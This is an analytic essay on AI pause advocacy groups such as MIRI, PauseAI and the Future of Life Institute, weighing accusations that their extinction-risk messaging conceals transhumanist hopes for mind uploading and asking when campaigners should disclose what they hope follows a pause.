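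Conservative critics have also accused effective altruists, who try to find the most effective ways of doing good, of building a fake grassroots campaign to infiltrate the right. The Dossier's *Astroturf and EA Dollars* makes this charge and treats the recruitment of Allen as a sign of the operation's sophistication. The Center for AI Safety did help create Humans First, and Tegmark did seek Allen out. But in ordinary political organising, too, people with money and a cause look for allies who can reach audiences they can't. Allen had spent five years attacking transhumanism before helping to found Humans First, so its funding can hardly have caused his hostility to AI.

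Spitfire News, repeating earlier reporting by Politico, says other critics suspect that warnings of extinction are a smokescreen for the largest AI companies, which want rules that suit them. The Center for AI Safety disputes this. The suspicion also seems unlikely to be true of a group like MIRI, which wants governments to stop those companies from building their main product.

These theories conflict. According to one, pause groups are hiding a transhumanist agenda; according to another, they are manipulating conservatives; and according to the last, they are working for the industry. No critic produces a document in which a pause group discusses dropping mind uploading as an argument for the sake of public opinion.

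### Is risk simply their reason?

Pause groups probably argue from extinction risk because they believe the argument. They keep using it even though it may lose them support. The Seismic Foundation's test ranked the extinction argument last, yet PauseAI still wants a movement focused on catastrophic risk, and MIRI still leads with the death of everyone. Fournes has argued on LessWrong that getting more people to "freak out" about AI quickly is the best way to lower the odds of extinction.

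The Future of Life Institute pays more attention to what voters like, and seems to choose which dangers to stress with the public in mind. Hardin reports that the institute tested the declaration's principles and found 83% agreement that humanity must remain in control of AI and 77% that companies must not exploit children. It also announced Protect What's Human, an advertising campaign of up to $8 million in five states. Only one of the declaration's 33 principles asks for a halt on superintelligence.

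That makes the institute the most likely of these groups to drop an aim that polled badly. Its fear of superintelligence could still be sincere, since a campaigner can pick the most popular of several things they believe. And its leaders show no sign of ever having wanted uploading. They have attacked people who would alter humanity and used the rejection of cloning as a model.

MIRI is the harder case, because its leaders hoped for uploading and now say little about it to the public. On the book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares invite readers who dislike enhancement to help stop AI first and argue about enhancement later. No other pause group comes closer to admitting that it sets such aims aside for the sake of an alliance. Yudkowsky and Soares are openly postponing a disagreement, and they could have decided to do that without seeing any polls.

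The safety and uploading arguments also overlap more than the accusation of a hidden motive suggests. Yudkowsky and Soares wanted uploads largely because smarter people might make superintelligence safe. If AI were not dangerous, they would lose most of their case for hurrying to upload anyone. They would still have a case for a halt if uploading proved impossible, so it is natural for them to lead with the danger.

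If a campaigner wanted a pause mainly for the sake of mind uploading and thought the danger from AI was small, arguing from risk would mean giving the public a reason that was not the campaigner's own. None of the leaders of these five groups has expressed those views.

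## Should pause advocates say what they hope comes after the pause?

An advocate who campaigns on risk but also hopes for mind uploading should disclose that hope without being asked if it would change when or how the pause ends. Otherwise, answering honestly when asked is probably enough.

### The charge of concealment

Critics rarely set out the charge step by step, but it seems to need four premises:

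1. The advocate asks the public to support a pause.
2. The advocate has a further aim for the pause, which is to make time for uploads.
3. Knowing about that aim would matter to the public's judgement of the pause.
4. People who ask for public support should disclose whatever would matter to that judgement.

The first is true of anyone who campaigns. The second is easy to overstate, because someone can hope that uploads arrive during a pause without wanting the pause for that reason. Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It* advises humanity to try several paths after a shutdown, not only human enhancement, which is quite different from designing a pause around uploading.

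The third premise is probably true of many people, since 59% of Americans opposed uploading in the 2023 survey by Pauketat and colleagues. The aim could matter to them because they expect it to lead to a different law, perhaps with a longer pause or an exemption for brain-emulation laboratories. Or they might expect the same law but trust the campaigner less. Some voters would also trust a campaigner less if they learned he was an atheist, yet few people think atheists must disclose their atheism before they talk about AI.

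So the fourth premise is too strong. It is easier to defend the narrower claim that campaigners should disclose an aim if it affects what the policy does, how long it lasts or who pays for it.

There is a case for pause advocates disclosing what they hope comes after the pause. Medical journals ask researchers to declare who funded them even when the data look sound, because readers can't check everything. Voters can't easily check whether superintelligence would kill everyone, so they rely partly on the speaker's judgement. Hoping for mind uploading could bias that judgement, for example by making a long halt look better than safety standards. In MIRI's case, though, the leaders' hopes may bias them against a halt, since they want humanity to build superintelligence one day and still call for a stop. Telling audiences about that hope might make the warning more believable, though nobody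 seems to have tested this.

### What would make the advocate lift the pause?

Suppose two campaigners hand out the same leaflet, which calls for a pause until researchers can show they know how to control superintelligence. One would still hand it out if uploading proved impossible, while the other would drop the pause as soon as uploading worked, whether or not anyone could control AI.

The first campaigner's leaflet is honest, but the second's misleads people about what would end the pause, one of the main things they need to know before supporting it. A campaigner who planned to extend the pause until uploads were ready, even after researchers had solved the control problem, would also mislead them. Everyone else would go without the benefits of stronger AI for a reason they had never heard.

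Yudkowsky and Soares are much closer to the first campaigner. They see uploads as a way to meet the safety condition, not as a replacement for it. But a voter who hears "until it is safe" probably imagines ordinary scientists checking each other's work, while greatly enhanced people might reach conclusions that nobody else could check. Anyone who expects the pause to end that way should say so when asked what "safe" would mean.

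A campaigner's hope for mind uploading stops being a private matter once it shapes the policy they propose. If they ask legislators to exempt emulation laboratories from a computing limit, or to fund brain scanning, the public has to be able to judge that request, and a safety argument for the pause doesn't address it.

### Agreeing for different reasons

Those who defend staying silent about what comes after the pause could appeal to the philosopher John Rawls's idea of an overlapping consensus, in which people with different religions and philosophies accept the same political principles for their own reasons. On this view, a transhumanist and a Baptist pastor can both support a pause without explaining the rest of their beliefs to each other.

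Rawls's idea fits a pause only loosely, because he was thinking of the basic principles of a society, not a single law. He also contrasted an overlapping consensus with a *modus vivendi*, a truce that each side would abandon if it became strong enough to win. The alliance between transhumanists and people who detest transhumanism looks more like a truce, since each side presumably hopes to prevail once the pause is in place. A truce can be honest, but only if both sides know it is a truce. Allies therefore have a stronger claim than people who read a leaflet to be told what advocates hope comes after the pause.

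Supporters' differing reasons for a pause also become a problem when they lead to different endings. In an online discussion of how openly to talk about AI danger, one commenter compared the call to stop AI with Iranian leftists' argument that the Shah's regime should stop. The commenter thought the leftists were right in some sense, but so much depended on how the regime stopped that the commenter no longer thought it a good argument to broadcast confidently. The commenter put the danger from AI at about 25% and feared that a coalition to stop it could make many possible futures worse. The obvious remedy is to write into the law how the pause ends. Supporters with different hopes would then at least have agreed to the same ending, although any of them could still campaign to change it later.

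### Soares's case for candour

That discussion took place under *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, a post by Soares (2025), one of the people critics accuse of concealment. He urges people who fear AI to say what they believe "loudly and often", even if they work in policy. In a comment, he says that people who worry about superintelligence make a mistake when they talk about something milder, such as terrorists using AI to make biological weapons, because they expect it to be better received. Soares thinks that the milder worry often isn't more popular, that it wastes the listener's attention, and that listeners can tell when somebody is holding back.

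Soares's main example is SB 1047, a California bill that more or less required AI companies to file annual safety reports. He had advised the drafters to be explicit about extinction. When the governor vetoed the bill in 2024, one drafter took this as proof that the advice was wrong, since the bill had already been slightly too controversial. Soares drew the opposite lesson, because politicians had treated the bill as ordinary red tape for a new industry. He thought it looked odd for people who feared that everyone would die to ask for annual reports. He recognises that the episode fits both views.

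His newer evidence comes from seeking endorsements for the book. Of about seven national security professionals approached, five gave strong praise, one gave a qualified statement and one had no time. This is encouraging, but it doesn't show what voters think. Most elected officials declined to comment, and no member of Congress who praised the book privately would do so in public.

Soares is recommending candour about danger, not about hopes for uploading. Whether his argument extends to uploading depends on the campaigner's motive. Someone who mainly wants uploading but talks about safety because it sounds better is making the mistake he describes. If the real motive is danger, the campaigner has already disclosed it, and two of Soares's points then count against bringing up uploading. It would use up attention, and it could make enemies of people who agree about the most important issue.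 In a footnote, he suggests telling a senator plainly what one believes and then working together "in areas where our interests overlap".

### Replies to Soares

A sceptical commenter thought a stronger SB 1047 would have been easier to attack and less likely to pass. Soares recalled saying at the time that his version was less likely to pass but would do more good to the public debate. The commenter also attributed the greater openness in Washington almost entirely to improvements in AI rather than to anyone's courage. Another person, replying to *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, thought the right amount of candour had changed over time. Their team had met resistance even to printing "extinction" and "AGI" in a 2023 report, but they thought honesty and effectiveness no longer conflicted by 2025.

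If so, uploading might one day become easier to mention too. For now, it seems about as hard to mention as "extinction" was in 2023, or harder.

One reply said that speakers can use too much or too little of what the writer called "frank futuristicness". A speaker who uses too little compares AI with untested vaccines and never says what could go wrong, while one who uses too much tells lawmakers about nanobots turning the universe into paperclips. The writer thought most people were well below the best level. Adding uploading to a warning about extinction would raise the level a lot.

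A former organiser at PauseAI also changed their mind about strategy. They had wanted to recruit people through worries other than extinction, such as copyright, and expected them to start worrying about extinction later, much as people who become vegan for the environment often come to care about animals. But when the managers of a Facebook group of 80,000 artists opposed to generative AI shared PauseAI's material, nobody took it up, and campaigns on copyright got little press. The organiser concluded that everything PauseAI does should put the risk of extinction first.

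The organiser was therefore rejecting recruitment through everyday harms, and said nothing about what should follow a pause. The story doesn't show whether campaigners should volunteer or hide a hope for uploads, but it gives a reason to doubt that a group could recruit people with uploading and then persuade them to care about safety. It is also one person's account, and it conflicts with the Seismic Foundation's message test, in which jobs and children did best.

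The organiser was answering a newcomer who did mention hopes for the future. The newcomer predicted that people would "blankly stare" at a speaker who warned that AI could take the planet apart and then promised humanity a destiny among the stars. This is only a guess about how people would react, but the speech it describes is fairly close to the upload message.

### The TESCREAL criticism

The best-known attack on the link with transhumanism comes from Timnit Gebru, an AI ethics researcher, and Émile Torres, a philosopher who used to share some of the views they criticize. They coined the acronym TESCREAL for seven movements: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. The first four look forward to enhanced humans, superhuman machines or life among the stars. The other three focus on thinking clearly, doing good effectively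 and caring about the far future.

In their 2024 paper, Gebru and Torres trace the drive to build artificial general intelligence to twentieth-century Anglo-American eugenics. They argue that the people behind this drive use the language of safety and benefiting humanity to escape accountability, and they urge researchers to build systems for defined tasks instead. They mainly criticize AI companies. *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page from Gebru's research institute, DAIR, presents the paper as an answer to why anyone wants to build such AI at all.

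Torres applied the criticism to pause advocates in Truthdig in October 2025. According to Torres, Yudkowsky and Soares count digital descendants as part of humanity, so they would not call it extinction if our species died out but left such descendants. Torres quotes Yudkowsky saying he would sacrifice all of humanity if that were the only reliable way to get godlike minds that care about each other and enjoy life, though Yudkowsky added that people do not face this choice. The quotations about replacing humans are all from Yudkowsky, so they are weaker evidence of Soares's views.

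Even if Torres is right about the definitions, they don't make the warning misleading. If a machine killed everyone and left nothing of value, that would count as extinction under either definition, though the two sides differ about what would count as success.

Torres has a better point about how long a halt should last. The book says humanity could still decide not to build superintelligence, which many readers will take to mean never, though MIRI's leaders only want to wait. Three in ten American adults say they never want superhuman AI, and for them the length of the halt matters more than uploading. Some groups do promise a permanent halt, including Stop AI, which uses civil disobedience and wants a binding international ban, according to UnHerd's *Inside the AI resistance* (2026). A voter choosing which group to support would want to know this difference, so MIRI should state its position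 somewhere more prominent than a footnote.

*The "TESCREAL" Bungle* argues the main reply, that the label groups too many different people together. Its author, Brennan, accepts that the label can help outsiders notice assumptions shared in Silicon Valley. Yudkowsky wants to pause AI and Marc Andreessen wants to speed it up, yet both expect minds descended from ours to spread across the stars. But Brennan objects that Torres treats anyone who holds one of these ideas as holding them all, even though an effective altruist can easily fear AI without being a transhumanist. On the charge of concealment, Brennan points out that every social movement tries to avoid needless controversy. That is a fair defence of leaving uploading off a leaflet, but it wouldn't excuse hiding how a pause would end.

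James Hughes and Eli Sennesh reply from the left in an essay that Bungacast's *Are we living in fast times* (2025) recommends to listeners. They compare the attack to a conspiracy theory and ask for a left-wing vision of the future instead of a blanket rejection.

### Has exposure cost the pause support?

Nobody appears to have measured whether such criticism changes public support for a pause. The forum post *Exploring the anti-TESCREAL ideology* notes that most of the debate has been about whether it is fair to link the movements and to attribute the most ambitious hopes to all their members. Torres gives no figures on public opinion either.

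The polls show no obvious damage from Torres's article. Support for a pause was almost the same in Verasight's survey, two months before the article, as in the Data for Progress poll eleven months after it. But most respondents had probably never heard of Torres or TESCREAL, so the comparison is almost useless for predicting what would happen if an opponent put Yudkowsky's remarks in a television advertisement.

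Torres also agrees that an uncontrollable superintelligence would probably kill everyone, and wants a stricter ban than MIRI does. Exposing what campaigners hope comes after a pause may therefore damage trust in them more than it damages support for a halt. But one committed critic's views are weak evidence of how voters would react, and voters who distrust a campaigner may also stop believing the warning.

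Suppose, for illustration, that a campaign loses five points of support among everyone it reaches if it volunteers its hope for mind uploading, and ten points among those who hear of it from an opponent if it stays silent. Silence then loses less support overall unless more than half the audience hears. Most voters won't, but legislators, journalists and coalition partners probably will, because it is their job to find out whom they are dealing with. On these numbers, a campaigner would do better to tell a senator about the hope for uploads than to print it on a leaflet.

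### Volunteering, answering or leaving it out

If advocates volunteer that they hope for mind uploading, opponents have nothing to reveal. But doing so can also mislead people, because listeners who hear about uploading in every speech will naturally think it is part of the law. It may tie a whole group to one member's hopes, too.

Advocates can avoid most of these problems by waiting until someone asks what they hope for, and then answering. A campaigner could say, "I'd want this pause even if uploading were impossible. I do hope uploading works one day, but you can support the pause without sharing that hope." This answer only works if its first sentence is true. It should also be the same for a church audience as for a room of programmers, since a recording made for one can reach the other.

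The weakness of this approach is that people can't ask about something they have never heard of. A short, easy-to-find public statement, in plain language, of what a group's leaders hope for would solve much of this problem.

It is defensible for a campaigner to leave the aim out of a short leaflet if their safety case doesn't depend on it. The omission becomes deception if they dodge a direct question about the aim, or if the pause would end on terms the leaflet doesn't mention.
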